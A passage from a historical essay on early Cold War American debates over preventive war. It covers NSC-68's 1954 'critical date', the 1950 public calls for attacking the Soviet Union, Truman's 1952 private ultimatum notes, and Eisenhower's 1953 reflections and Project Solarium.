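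Isolation would bring the same result sooner, by leaving the Soviet Union to dominate most of Europe and Asia. NSC-68 said that many Americans might then favor a surprise attack out of desperation, but that Moscow would probably strike first.

NSC-68 ruled out a showdown in half a sentence, saying that the United States "is not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic ..." to force an agreement. It stated this as a fact about the country and did not argue that the country ought to refrain from such threats. Its chapter on atomic weapons even said that getting the hydrogen bomb first would let the United States put more pressure on Moscow for a while.

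### How did they arrive at 1954?

NSC-68 took the date 1954 from a short calculation in its chapter on Soviet capabilities. The calculation began with a CIA forecast of the Soviet stockpile, based on what known or suspected Soviet plants could produce. The State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission had accepted the forecast. The table compares it with the later estimates from CNDP India.

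| Year | Forecast in NSC-68, middle of the year | Later estimate, CNDP India |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10–20 | 5 |
| 1951 | 25–45 | 25 |
| 1952 | 45–90 | 50 |
| 1953 | 70–135 | 120 |
| 1954 | 200 | 150 |

American intelligence had no proper estimate of how many Soviet atomic bombs would reach their targets, so NSC-68 suggested assuming 40 to 60 percent for planning purposes. At 50 percent, a stockpile of 200 would put 100 bombs on American targets, which NSC-68 said "would seriously damage this country." It therefore called the day the Soviet stockpile reached 200 "a critical date." That day was expected in 1954, which became known as the year of maximum danger.

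A different guess about delivery would change the date only slightly. If 60 percent of the bombs arrived, the Soviets would need 167 to land 100, and on the forecast's figures they would have had that many around the beginning of 1954. If only 40 percent arrived, they would need 250, which at the forecast rate of growth they would have reached by late 1954 or early 1955. NSC-68 allowed for some delay in its conclusions, which placed the danger "within the next four or five years."

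The assumption that the Soviets would aim all 200 bombs at the United States is more doubtful. In the same chapter, NSC-68 lists laying waste to Britain and destroying the vital centers of Western Europe among the things a large surprise attack could do, and any bombs used there would not have been available for American targets. Soviet crews would also have been flying one-way missions at the limit of their range, and the calculation assumed that they achieved surprise and met no better defenses than the United States had already planned.

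The forecast was fairly good. Later estimates of the Soviet stockpile for 1951 to 1953 fall within its ranges, and the stockpile seems to have reached 200 in 1955, a year later than forecast. After badly misjudging when the first Soviet bomb would come, American analysts did much better at predicting how quickly the stockpile would grow. But they gave a range for every year except 1954, the year for which NSC-68 most needed one.

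NSC-68 named 1954 as the year the Soviet Union would be able to do this damage, but did not predict an attack that year. It repeated an earlier finding that Soviet leaders probably did not intend war with the United States at the time. It was concerned about how those leaders might behave once they had the means. If the Kremlin came to think that a surprise attack could cancel out American atomic superiority, it "might be tempted to strike swiftly and with stealth."

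### The case for war

NSC-68 gives a reasonably fair account of the arguments for war. The first was that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and was holding back its full military force only because that suited it for the moment. On this view, the United States was also at war, whether it admitted this or not, and should act accordingly.

Some advocates of preventive war also argued that democracies would never make the effort needed to defeat the Soviet Union unless they were fighting. NSC-68 called this "a powerful argument in the light of history" and did not rebut it directly. It said the free world would have to show that the argument was wrong.

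Both arguments depended on the assumption that the United States could launch and sustain an attack heavy enough to give it a decisive advantage in a long war, or perhaps to win quickly.

The passage leaves out the strongest argument for war, that the chance to win was about to disappear. Other chapters of NSC-68 contain all the material for that argument, and an advocate could have used them to build a better case for preventive war than the one the passage answers. NSC-68 predicts that the military balance will worsen and dates the danger to 1954. It also describes a severe commitment problem. It presumes that Moscow will for some time sign agreements only if it expects to gain more than the West by cheating, and it says that effective control of atomic weapons will have to wait for a drastic change in Soviet policy.

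### The case against it

In 1950 the United States could mount only an atomic offensive. NSC-68's first objection to attacking was that such an offensive would probably not make the Kremlin surrender, even if the bombers destroyed every target on the list. Harmon's committee had raised the same doubt a year earlier.

A second objection was that a Soviet invasion of Western Europe and a long war there would destroy free institutions and many of the people who valued them.

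NSC-68 also objected to a surprise attack on moral grounds. It expected most Americans to support the war, but warned that responsibility for starting it would be "morally corrosive." Many would doubt that the war was just, or that the government had tried everything else first. These doubts would be more common in Western Europe, particularly after the Soviets had occupied it and killed their most articulate opponents. A victorious United States would need Western Europeans' cooperation to build a stable peace.

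Finally, NSC-68 argued that victory would bring the country "little if at all closer" to winning the contest of ideas. It described the Cold War as a dispute over which kind of society could work and hold people's loyalty, and bombing Soviet cities would not settle that dispute.

The first two objections depended on the forces available in 1950. More bombs would weaken the first and a stronger NATO would weaken the second, so the build-up NSC-68 recommended would have removed some of the paper's own reasons for not attacking. This helps explain why some historians have suspected that the build-up was really meant to prepare for a later showdown. The other two objections would have been just as strong with 2,000 bombs as with 300. NSC-68 admitted that they were "imponderable" but held that they were no less weighty and ruled out an attack.

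### The exception

NSC-68 made one exception to its rejection of preventive war. The United States could strike first if its attack was "demonstrably" a response to "a blow which is on its way or about to be delivered." The exception was needed because NSC-68 defined preventive war as any attack not provoked by a military attack on the United States or its allies, which included preemption. NSC-68 even recommended preemption, since the advantage of landing the first blow was growing. It said the United States should be ready to strike with its full weight, "if possible, before the Soviet blow is actually delivered."

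"Demonstrably" sets a high standard of proof, and the drafters had reason to think nobody could meet it. According to Wilson, Nitze told his staff in February 1950 that the Joint Chiefs now informally believed the Soviet Union could begin a major attack without the usual signs of mobilization. NSC-68 gives no guidance on how much evidence a president should wait for. That question became more pressing later in the decade, as American war plans came to rely on striking first.

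NSC-68 rejected preventive war, but it also rejected a pledge never to use atomic weapons first. In January 1950 Nitze had suggested beginning the review with a presumption in favor of using them only in retaliation. By April his group was arguing that, with Western armies so weak, Moscow would take such a pledge as an admission of weakness and the allies would think the United States meant to abandon them.

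### If two arsenals might cause a war, why wait for the second?

NSC-68 warned that two large atomic arsenals might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war." That warning seems to give a state a strong reason to attack while the other side's arsenal is still small. But NSC-68 argued that the danger came from American vulnerability as well as the size of the arsenals, because the Kremlin would be tempted only if a surprise attack could leave it decisively ahead. The United States could therefore reduce the temptation by becoming less vulnerable, even if the Soviet arsenal stayed intact.

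Air defenses and better warning would reduce the share of Soviet bombs that got through. If that share fell from half to a quarter, the Soviets would need 400 bombs to land 100, instead of 200. At the forecast pace for 1953 and 1954, roughly 100 bombs a year, that would delay the critical date by about two years. Civil defense would reduce the harm each bomb did. More American bombs, and better protection for them, would ensure that the United States could still retaliate. Larger armies would let the West resist a local attack without starting an atomic war. NSC-68 expressed the hope that these measures would allow the date to be "pushed into the future." Like Bismarck's policy, it aimed to raise v₂ by arming.

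But the build-up could only buy time, because the Soviet stockpile would go on growing. NSC-68 counted on the Soviet Union changing from within. If the West held firm for long enough, it argued, the Kremlin would have to adjust, withdraw from some of its positions and eventually change the Soviet system itself. It gave no estimate of how long that might take. Someone who doubted that it would ever happen could fairly object that the build-up only postponed the danger until both sides had more bombs.

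The build-up itself could also be dangerous. NSC-68 acknowledged that rearming carried some risk of war, and argued that the risk would grow the longer the United States delayed. It said much less about how Moscow would see an American government that had a large arsenal and a policy of striking before an enemy's blow landed. Soviet leaders might have felt the very temptation to strike that NSC-68 warned of, and for the reason it gave.

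### Did the Soviet leaders have a plan?

The importance of 1954 depended on what the Soviet leaders wanted, and American officials disagreed about that. In February 1950, while Nitze's group was writing NSC-68, the CIA sent the other intelligence agencies a draft on Soviet intentions and on whether the Soviet bomb made war more likely. Their comments showed that the agencies could not agree soon.

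George Kennan, whom Nitze had just replaced as head of the Policy Planning Staff, wrote his own review of American policy on 17 February. *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998), a conference paper very hostile to Nitze, quotes it at length and notes that the review never reached Acheson. Kennan thought the main Soviet threat was political. He saw no sudden turn for the worse in the Cold War, and wrote that the Soviet bomb "adds no new fundamental element to the picture." He also wrote that the idea of Moscow using the hydrogen bomb to force other countries to accept its terms was "thus far solely of our own manufacture."

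That last remark is central to the argument about preventive war. Kennan accepted that the Soviet Union would become stronger but did not expect it to be able to dictate terms, so waiting looked much safer to him. He was right that no Soviet leader had yet made such a threat. But the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb less than six months earlier, so there had been little time to learn how it would behave with an arsenal.

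Llewellyn Thompson, a senior State Department official for European affairs, objected in his comments on the *Draft report to the President and the State–Defense Staff study* that the conclusions did not follow from the analysis. The draft called for sharp increases in military spending without examining what existing programs would achieve. Thompson suspected that a proper study would show a need to use the money better rather than to spend a great deal more.

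Charles Bohlen, another of the State Department's Soviet specialists, continued the argument after he returned from Paris in 1951 to become the department's counselor. In July he complained to Nitze that the latest version still treated the Soviet Union as "a mechanical chess player" carrying out a plan for world domination. He particularly disliked its claim that Moscow might well turn to preventive war if it could not stop Western rearmament by gentler means. This claim applied the Americans' own argument about a closing window to the Soviet Union. If it was correct, the build-up meant to delay the danger could have brought it sooner.

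Nitze replied that he had never claimed Stalin had a timetable. The 1998 conference paper calls this reply lame but acknowledges that the word "timetable" appears nowhere in his group's papers. Nitze added in 1975 that NSC-68 had ranked Soviet aims, with the Communist Party's hold on power first, the security of the Soviet Union second and expansion third. The chapter on the Kremlin's design does put power at home first, but adds that Soviet leaders believed they could keep that power only by extending it and eventually eliminating all effective opposition. The ranking is therefore a weaker defense than Nitze suggested, because a government that thinks it must expand to survive is not much less dangerous than one that puts expansion first.

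Others doubted that Soviet leaders had a date for war in mind. Early in 1951 Joyce, a member of Nitze's own staff, passed around a speech by Leslie Stevens, an admiral who had been naval attaché in Moscow. Stevens did not believe the Soviets planned a global war "on any specific date." Joyce noted that the speech had caused quite a stir in the air force.

Bohlen gave his fullest account in *The Bases of Soviet Action*, written for a review of the whole policy that the National Security Council ordered in October 1951. He argued that since 1917 Soviet leaders had chosen power over doctrine whenever the two conflicted, and had never sacrificed the Soviet state to world revolution. He thought a major war would endanger their rule even if they were winning it, because it would strain the economy, loosen their grip on Eastern Europe, encourage defections and strengthen the army at the party's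 expense.

But Bohlen accepted that Soviet leaders would probably attack if they could deliver a "decisive" blow without serious risk to their regime. By "decisive" he meant a blow that left the United States incapable of further serious action. So Bohlen and Nitze agreed that a large enough Soviet advantage would be extremely dangerous, and they disagreed partly about how large it had to be. By Bohlen's standard, 1954 was probably too early. A hundred bombs might have seriously damaged the United States, but unless they also destroyed most of SAC, the Soviet Union would have faced retaliation from an arsenal many times the size of its own.

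Nitze himself later used a much higher figure. In a November 1952 draft, which Wilson describes, he and a colleague wrote that 500 or more bombs would destroy the country's ability to recover. They did not explain where the number came from.

The two men eventually settled on wording that included both views. Nitze complained in July 1952 that the new papers underestimated the risks and were internally inconsistent.

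### What became of the date?

Truman asked for details and costs before adopting the program, and on 4 May 1950 he told reporters that the next defense budget would be smaller. The Korean War, which began in June, changed his mind. He approved the paper's conclusions as policy on 30 September, and in December the National Security Council recorded his order to enlarge and speed up the programs. According to Teaching American History's introduction to *NSC 68*, the budget request for the armed services rose from less than $13 billion in the spring of 1950 to more than $60 billion in 1951.

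Eisenhower's government dropped the 1954 date. In June 1953 he approved *Restatement of Basic National Security Policy* (Lay, 1953), which replaced NSC-68. Like NSC-68, it rejected preventive war and isolation, but it called for forces that the country could afford to maintain for as long as necessary, "not designed to meet any assumed date of greatest danger." The new government had concluded that the cost of preparing for a deadline could seriously weaken the American economy, and it now counted this as a second threat to the country. It was no more optimistic about Soviet weapons, which it expected to be able to damage the United States critically within the next few years.

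A later CIA estimate put the Soviet stockpile at about 300 bombs by mid-1955, within a range of 200 to 600. Even the lowest figure met NSC-68's threshold, but no attack came. Nitze could have credited the American build-up with preventing one, since the arsenal was more than five times as large in 1954 as in 1950. But in January 1953 he had written Acheson a gloomy memorandum on how vulnerable the country remained, and he thought Western armies were still far too weak. If the danger was as great as he had believed in 1950, a build-up he considered inadequate was enough to contain it.

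## What happened when officials called for preventive war in public in 1950?

The secret paper NSC-68 rejected preventive war. In late August 1950, two months into the Korean War, the secretary of the Navy argued for such a war in front of a large crowd, and within about a week an Air Force general offered to carry out the attack. Truman rejected the idea in a broadcast on 1 September. But a senior official urged him to make a nuclear threat in January 1951, and in two private notes in 1952 Truman himself imagined threatening to destroy the Soviet Union.

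### Korea and the unspoken threat

*Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988) describes a meeting between Truman and his advisers on the evening of 25 June, just after the war began. Truman asked Vandenberg whether American aircraft could destroy the Soviet bases near Korea, and Vandenberg said they could if they used atomic bombs. Truman then ordered plans for an atomic attack in case the Soviet Union entered the fighting, and nobody at the meeting objected. Because the plans depended on the Soviets choosing to join the war, they were not plans for preventive war.

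Truman was more reluctant to threaten Moscow openly. On 7 July, CIA director Hillenkoetter proposed asking the United Nations to approve the use of the atomic bomb. Truman declined and told the cabinet that the Soviets were "seventy percent bluffers." The next day LeMay received orders to send B-29s to Europe as a show of force, as the United States had done during the Berlin blockade in 1948.

Dingman thinks American leaders had learned from Berlin that the bomb might work best without an explicit threat, because its reputation could exceed what the bombers could do. When the Korean War began, SAC had no aircraft equipped for atomic bombs outside the continental United States, and its planners thought it would take three months to bomb Moscow into submission. Anyone who publicly threatened war therefore undermined the president's methods as well as his policy.

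### "Aggressors for peace"

Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, was an unlikely person to start a public argument about strategy. He was an Omaha lawyer and prominent Catholic layman who had admitted on taking the job that he knew little about naval affairs, and he had attracted little notice in his 15 months in office. On 25 August he spoke at the Boston naval shipyard's 150th anniversary celebration. TIME magazine reported an audience of 100,000 and described the risk he took in his speech as deliberate.

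Matthews told the crowd that Americans should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace." Pace explains in *What Are We Waiting For* that Matthews took the American Revolution as his model. He praised the patriots for starting a war with Britain and becoming "aggressors for freedom," and said Americans might now have to become "aggressors for peace." He conceded that democracies did not usually seek harmony through violence, but thought the United States might have to change.

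The American Revolution was a poor precedent for the war Matthews proposed. Britain could end the Revolution by letting the colonies go, but it is hard to say what the Soviet Union could have done to satisfy a demand for "cooperation." Pace's account of the speech mentions no terms that Moscow could have accepted and no date by which the American lead would run out. Matthews justified aggression by its purpose, and he could have given the same speech if the Soviet Union had never tested a bomb. Because he wanted the country to announce its intention first, his proposal was closer to a showdown than to a surprise attack.

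Some Americans were enthusiastic. Four days after the speech, a New Yorker named Edwin Hopkins sent Matthews the words of a marching song called "What Are We Waiting For." Pace concludes from the letters that many supporters thought atomic bombs would simply win the war, and that they knew little about how many bombs existed or how hard they would be to deliver. The government was partly responsible, since it kept the size of the stockpile secret.

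### The general's offer

Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, was more specific. If someone gave him the order, he said, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week." He was telling the public that the Air Force could carry out the doctrine he taught.

His confidence is hard to reconcile with the Harmon report, whose officers had known too little about the Soviet atomic plants to assign even one bomb to them. American intelligence may have improved in the 15 months since, but it would have had to improve a great deal to support a promise to destroy all the plants in a week.

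TIME's *Background For War* (1950), an article for general readers, pointed out another weakness in Anderson's offer. By "nests" he evidently meant the factories, and destroying them would have left the bombs that the Soviets had already made and hidden. TIME guessed that there were 10 to 60 of them. The later estimate for 1950 is about five, so Soviet retaliation would probably have been weaker than TIME's readers feared. But an American president could not have known this and would have had to plan for the larger number.

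TIME also worked out much of NSC-68's argument without having seen it. The article's case for war rested on the same threat, a couple of hundred Soviet bombs. Its case against war included the loss of Western Europe, which TIME thought was worth more to Moscow than all the targets the Americans could bomb. Anyone who followed the news could have reasoned the same way, although the numbers in NSC-68 were secret.

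### What did Truman say, and whom did he punish?

Truman gave a broadcast address on 1 September that was mostly about Korea. Toward the end he listed eight American beliefs and aims. The seventh was that Americans "do not believe in aggressive or preventive war," which he called "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States" (Truman Library, 1950). He did not mention Matthews or Anderson.

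He had practical reasons to say this. In the same broadcast he described plans to increase the armed forces from about one and a half million people to nearly three million, so he had to persuade other countries that the United States wasn't preparing to attack them. He also needed to keep the support of the 53 United Nations members, out of 59, that had backed the defense of South Korea. And he appealed to the Chinese to stay out of the war, but they would have had little reason to trust him if members of his government were talking about starting a bigger one.

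The broadcast is therefore uncertain evidence of why Truman opposed preventive war. He gave a reason based on what kind of country the United States was, but he could not have publicly repeated the doubts in NSC-68 about an atomic offensive without weakening the deterrent he relied on.

Vandenberg removed Anderson from the Air War College. Gentile explains that Anderson had publicly challenged the policy of containing the Soviet Union rather than rolling it back, and had terrified the American people. But Anderson had lectured on striking first since 1947 without losing his post, so the Air Force punished him for taking the argument outside the college.

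Matthews kept his job as secretary until 1951 and then became ambassador to Ireland, according to the guide to the Truman Library's *Matthews, Francis P. Papers*. A photograph at the Truman Library (1950) shows him in November on an inspection tour of naval bases in the Far East.

It isn't clear why the general suffered more than the secretary, who was more senior and had called for war just as plainly. One possible reason is that foreign governments would take more notice of a bomber general naming his targets than of a lawyer giving a speech about the Revolution. Truman may also have preferred to move the secretary, a political ally, quietly a few months later. Either way, the penalties were for public statements, and officials could still hold the same views and argue for them in secret.

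The penalties quieted officials. TIME credited Truman with having "effectively, and prudently, muffled" their discussion of preventive war. But the penalties also drew more attention to Anderson's views. Brodie wrote to Anderson on 2 September that the incident had put his views before the nation "in a much more forceful and commanding way" than would otherwise have been possible.

### Symington's paper

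The argument returned inside the government in January 1951, when American forces were still struggling after China entered the Korean War. Symington, who had been secretary of the Air Force until April 1950, sent the National Security Council a paper that became NSC 100, *Recommended Policies and Actions in Light of the Grave World Situation*. He began by claiming that the United States was in a war of survival and was losing it.

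Symington wanted American troops to leave Korea. The Navy and Air Force would then blockade China and attack its supply lines and, where the military thought it advisable, the Manchurian industries that supported the war. He also wanted the United States to announce that further aggression by the Soviet Union or its satellites, in areas it would name, would lead to the atomic bombing of the Soviet Union itself. He thought the United States should go ahead without its allies if they objected.

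His main reason was that the American atomic advantage would shrink every week. He wrote that by some time in 1952 the Soviets would be able to cripple the United States and destroy much of its power to retaliate. That was two years earlier than the date in NSC-68. He saw no value in a thousand stored American bombs if a hundred Soviet ones could destroy the means of delivering them. He answered the usual argument for patience, that the West could buy time to rearm, by saying that time favored the Soviets.

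Symington said these facts were "not arguments in favor of" widening the war into a general one to avoid defeat later. He wanted a "political showdown," and the term fits, even though his main threat was meant to prevent new Soviet moves. The threat was dangerous because it would have been easy to trigger. He thought the communists would probably take Korea, Indochina and most of Southeast Asia, particularly if American policy did not change. If the announcement failed to stop them in a place the United States had named, Truman would have had to choose between bombing Moscow over a country like Indochina and admitting he had been bluffing.

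NSC 100 also contained strong evidence against taking that risk. Symington admitted that atomic bombing "by itself cannot win a war against Soviet Russia." He expected obsolete aircraft and missing equipment to limit American bomber strength for the next 18 months, and he called American air defenses almost negligible. He told the council not to count on NATO in a war in 1951 or 1952. He was not sure of keeping British air bases, yet he wanted to stop letting allied fears shape policy. This is close to case (c) in the two-period model, in which the leading state is exposed later but is also too weak to gain from fighting now.

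### "Top Secret malarky"

Truman did not adopt Symington's plan. The council discussed NSC 100 on 24 January, and Truman referred it to the State and Defense departments, which were already reviewing American strategy.

He was blunter about a separate memorandum that Symington sent him at about the same time, *Current History of National Planning Policy*. In it Symington attacked containment, which he thought let the Soviets decide where and when the United States had to fight. He pointed out that the Soviets had not attacked Berlin, because they believed an attack would mean general war, and he suggested extending the same principle to the rest of the world.

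Truman covered the early pages of Symington's memorandum with comments. He wrote "Not true" beside the claim that the United States was losing on nearly all fronts, and answered the complaint that the free nations were always on the defensive by listing Berlin, Greece, Turkey and Korea. He wrote "Bunk" or "More bunk" beside several other passages, and at the end he told "My dear Stu" that it was as big a lot of "Top Secret malarky" as he had ever read. He seems never to have returned the memorandum.

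Truman's comments are about whether the United States was losing. He thought containment was working, so he had no reason to expect the steady retreat that made waiting look hopeless to Symington. In the model's terms, his estimate of v₂ was higher than Symington's. But he wrote nothing beside the passages about the growing Soviet stockpile, which were the stronger part of Symington's case, and he raised no moral objection. This suggests his confidence in the political contest mattered to him, though a few angry words in a margin cannot show that it mattered most.

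### The notes of 1952

A year later, Truman wrote down a more extreme threat than Symington's. Talks to end the Korean War had dragged on since the previous summer, and on 27 January 1952 he wrote a note to himself comparing communist governments to the heads of gambling and drug rackets. The "proper approach now," he wrote, would be to give Moscow a ten-day ultimatum (Truman Library transcript, 1952). Unless China withdrew from Korea and the Soviet Union stopped supplying China, the United States would blockade the Chinese coast and destroy every military base in Manchuria. If there was further interference, it would eliminate whatever ports or cities it had to.

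He then added a demand that the Soviets free Poland, Hungary, Romania and the Baltic states. "This means all out war," he wrote. He wrote that the United States would eliminate ten cities, including Moscow, Leningrad, Peking and Shanghai, and every manufacturing plant in China and the Soviet Union. He didn't mention atomic bombs, but no other weapon could have done this.

Truman wrote the second note on 18 May, after the talks had broken down over prisoners of war. American negotiators had predicted that about 116,000 prisoners would agree to go home, but when asked, only about 73,000 of 132,000 wanted to. Truman refused to send the rest back by force. His note was a speech for his negotiators, who were to ask the communists whether they wanted an end to the fighting or "China and Siberia destroyed," and then read aloud from Confucius, the Declaration of Independence and the Gospel of Matthew.

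Truman delivered neither ultimatum. Barton Bernstein, a historian who published both notes in the Foreign Service Journal (1980), found no evidence that Truman had seriously considered delivering one. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, said he had no hint that Truman was thinking this way. The notes also surprised Averell Harriman and Dean Rusk, who had worked for Truman.

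### Was he venting or tempted?

Bernstein thought the January note probably let Truman release his anger in private and stay in control in public. Truman had written a similar note in 1946, saying that the United States should get plenty of atomic bombs and "drop one on Stalin." Charles Burton Marshall, a former member of Nitze's staff, said a president is responsible for his actions and not his fantasies. He compared the notes to the daydreams of Walter Mitty, a timid man in a James Thurber story who imagines himself a hero.

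But Bernstein also took the notes as a sign of what Truman could imagine. Truman saw the war as a struggle between Christianity and "Anti-Christ," and Bernstein thought such convictions could make preventive and nuclear war thinkable. Part of the January note was also close to real policy. Three weeks earlier, Acheson had told Churchill and Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, that if there was no armistice, or if one broke down, the United States would want to bomb China and cut off its sea trade. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, assured them that the targets would be military and that the United States did not intend to use atomic bombs, since no suitable targets had appeared so far. In the note, Truman added the ultimatum to Moscow and the destruction of cities.

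Those additions do not fit easily with how Truman felt about the bomb in 1945. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein (2025) draws on the diary of Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, who recorded Truman telling the cabinet the day after Nagasaki that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. That December, in a draft speech to journalists, Truman described the bomb as a force for "the wholesale slaughter of human beings." Wellerstein also argues that Truman had mistakenly expected the first target to be purely military. By 1952 he must have known that bombing Moscow or Shanghai would kill huge numbers of civilians.

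This makes it more likely that Truman was venting, but it can't settle the matter, because six years of the Cold War could have hardened him. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) describes Wellerstein's book as being about how Truman's thinking on the bomb changed during his presidency.

The notes are also poor evidence that he was tempted by preventive war in particular. He didn't mention the Soviet stockpile in either of them, or a lead that the United States was about to lose. He wanted to end a war already under way, and he was furious about broken agreements. In May he wrote that a communist signature "wouldn't be worth the paper" it was on. That is a crude version of the commitment problem, but he based it on past betrayals, not on a forecast of Soviet strength.

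Most likely, Truman was letting off steam and never came close to sending an ultimatum. But the notes show that he imagined threatening the Soviet Union in some detail, so an inability to imagine it can't explain why he refused to do so. He had also turned down a milder proposal from Symington.

Truman wrote in his memoirs that it was foolish to think that war could stop war, and that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." This objection is more practical than the one in his broadcast, because it holds that preventive war defeats its own purpose. Gentile warns that Truman was looking back at 1945 to 1950 through ideas about deterrence that developed later. Readers also could not compare the memoirs with the January note, which the Truman Library did not open until late 1978. *Truman and nuclear war* (Marcy, 1980) reports that the *New York Times* printed an abridged version of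 the note on 3 August 1980.

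## Why did Eisenhower consider preventive war and then rule it out?

Truman had to answer other people's arguments for preventive war, but Eisenhower raised the question himself, in a private memorandum of 8 September 1953 to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He then adopted a cheaper way to deter the Soviet Union, which removed much of his stated reason for considering preventive war. Eleven months after the memorandum, he told reporters that he wouldn't listen seriously to anyone who proposed such a war.

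### The memorandum of September 1953

The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August, and Dulles wanted "a spectacular effort to relax world tensions." Eisenhower's reply, published in the State Department Office of the Historian's *United States National Security Policy*, began with international control of nuclear weapons. He wrote that if Soviet leaders knew how destructive the weapons were and still refused any honest effort to control them, one had to assume that they were thinking of using them. The United States would then have to be ready, at a moment's notice, to do more damage to the Soviet Union than it could expect to suffer.

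That would deter an attack, but Eisenhower thought that if the contest went on indefinitely, the cost would drive Americans either to war or into "some form of dictatorial government." They would then have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate."

Unlike Symington, who expected the Soviet Union to catch up, Eisenhower assumed that the United States could stay ahead but worried about what staying ahead forever would do to the country. In the two-period model, this is the case where spending on arms grows until fighting looks better than waiting. A war fought for this reason fits the definition of preventive war only loosely, because he expected the burden of deterrence to get worse, not the military balance. But the United States would still have been starting a war at a time of its choosing,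 with no Soviet attack on the way.

The sentence is limited evidence that Eisenhower favored preventive war. Americans would have to "consider" a war only if the Soviets refused a fair offer and the cost of deterrence became unbearable, and three months earlier he had approved a policy that rejected preventive war. But he was writing in secret to his closest adviser on foreign policy, with no audience to impress or frighten, so the memorandum is better evidence of what he was willing to think about than a speech would be.

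Eisenhower pursued the offer but not the idea of war. A few days later he suggested that the two powers contribute nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use, which became the basis of his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. Neither side would have had to give up its bombs, so a Soviet refusal would have revealed little about whether Moscow meant to use them.

### What Project Solarium could recommend

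Eisenhower had already ordered a review of American strategy that summer. In *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (Eisenhower, 1953), he asked Dulles to lend people to a secret project of about six weeks at the National War College. The organizers suggested a cover story that the participants were reviewing education in national security.

Project Solarium's three task forces each developed a different policy. Lay (1953) summarized their instructions and findings for the council that July in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*.

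| Task force | Policy it had to develop | Limits on war |
|---|---|---|
| A | Keep up strong forces, build up the allies, and exploit Soviet weaknesses by political, economic and psychological means | Must not materially increase the risk of general war, but could resist Soviet expansion by force even at grave risk of one |
| B | Draw a line around the Soviet bloc and warn Moscow not to send troops across it | General war if Soviet bloc forces crossed the line |
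| C | Disrupt the Soviet bloc and weaken Moscow's hold on it | Could run a greater risk of general war, but must not start one |

None of the three task forces could recommend preventive war, though Task Force B came closest to discussing it. It wrote that the United States had two major alternatives, a preventive war "while the U.S. has a wide lead in atomic weapons" or a policy that would preserve peace for as long as possible. The summary gives no reason for rejecting the first, only the sentence "Preventive war is rejected." Task Force B proposed a very large deterrent threat, which was not a showdown because it demanded only that the Soviets stay where they were.

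Task Force C was more aggressive. It estimated that the Soviet Union would need five years before it could deal the United States a destructive blow, and it planned around that period. Its aims included ending Soviet domination outside Russia's traditional borders and destroying the communist apparatus in the free world. Under existing policy, officials expected to achieve such aims only by winning a general war, but Task Force C claimed it could achieve them through cold war. Even if the United States never fired first, the Soviet leaders might have gone to war rather than lose Eastern Europe.

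The case for preventive war depended heavily on whether time favored the United States, and the task forces disagreed about this. Task Force C concluded from its study of the Soviet threat that time had been working against the West. Task Force A assumed the opposite, that Soviet power would decline if the free world stayed strong for long enough. But its instructions included this assumption, so its report was weak evidence for it.

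Eisenhower does not seem to have liked the case for taking greater risks. While listening to it, he pencilled a note: "Global war as a defense of freedom. Almost contradiction in terms." Andrew Goodpaster, an Army colonel who served on Task Force C, claimed years later that Eisenhower had rejected the task force's policy from the start and made sure it did not prevail. People often remember a president's decisions as firmer than they were, but the note supports Goodpaster's account. Eisenhower therefore already had doubts about global war when he wrote to Dulles in September, and he raised the possibility anyway.

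### The cost of waiting

The memorandum to Dulles depended on the claim that the country could not bear the cost of deterrence forever. The Solarium task forces had already disputed this claim. All three agreed that defense spending in an emergency was limited by the country's capacity to produce, not by the danger of bankruptcy. Task Force A put the cost of its policy at about $40 billion a year or somewhat more, and thought the economy could sustain that spending for ten years or longer.

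Eisenhower worried about Americans' freedom as well as money. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 163d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records a discussion of the defense of North America on 24 September 1953. Eisenhower said that nobody had found a way to meet the Soviet threat without imposing ever greater controls on the economy and on people's freedom. The problem, he said, was to meet it without turning the country into "a garrison state." He called this a paradox, because the United States was defending a way of life by methods that endangered it.

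He returned to this two weeks later, as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 165th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) shows. The Joint Chiefs had argued that the United States must defeat the Soviet threat even if that changed the American way of life. Eisenhower preferred their frankness to the vaguer drafts but did not accept their conclusion. He said Americans would voluntarily make sacrifices for one, two or three years, but no eloquence could persuade them to do so indefinitely, and the government would then have to compel them. The country could "lick the whole world," he said, if it was willing to adopt Hitler's system.

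The fear of a garrison state can support either side of the argument about preventive war. In the memorandum to Dulles, it was a reason to consider war, which might end the burden. But a general war would have brought a garrison state's controls at once. According to Task Force A, existing mobilization plans allotted as much as 66 percent of the country's output to such a war, a share the group thought unrealistically high. Unless the war was short and keeping the peace afterward cost little, it would have created the garrison state it was meant to prevent.

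George Humphrey, the secretary of the treasury, said at the October meeting that the budget depended on the kind of conflict the government expected. If the United States meant to face the Soviet threat over a very long time, it had to cut its spending. If it expected a Soviet attack within a year, or thought it "might be compelled to attack the Soviet Union," it should spend more. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, and Dulles both objected to putting a balanced budget ahead of defense, but Eisenhower leaned toward Humphrey's view of what the country could sustain. By choosing forces the country could afford for decades, Eisenhower also chose not to build up for a war on a particular date.

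The National Security Council adopted NSC 162/2, the main statement of the policy known as the New Look, on 29 October 1953, according to Teaching American History's *Statement of Policy by the National Security Council* (1953). The policy relied on nuclear weapons to do much of what would otherwise require large, expensive armies. The drafters wanted to use the years before both sides had plenty of nuclear weapons to build up Western strength and negotiate with Moscow. In the council minutes published by the Office of the Historian, one speaker answered complaints that the policy lacked sharpness by listing what it contained, including an emphasis on "massive retaliatory offensive capability" and a willingness to consider any genuine chance of a settlement.

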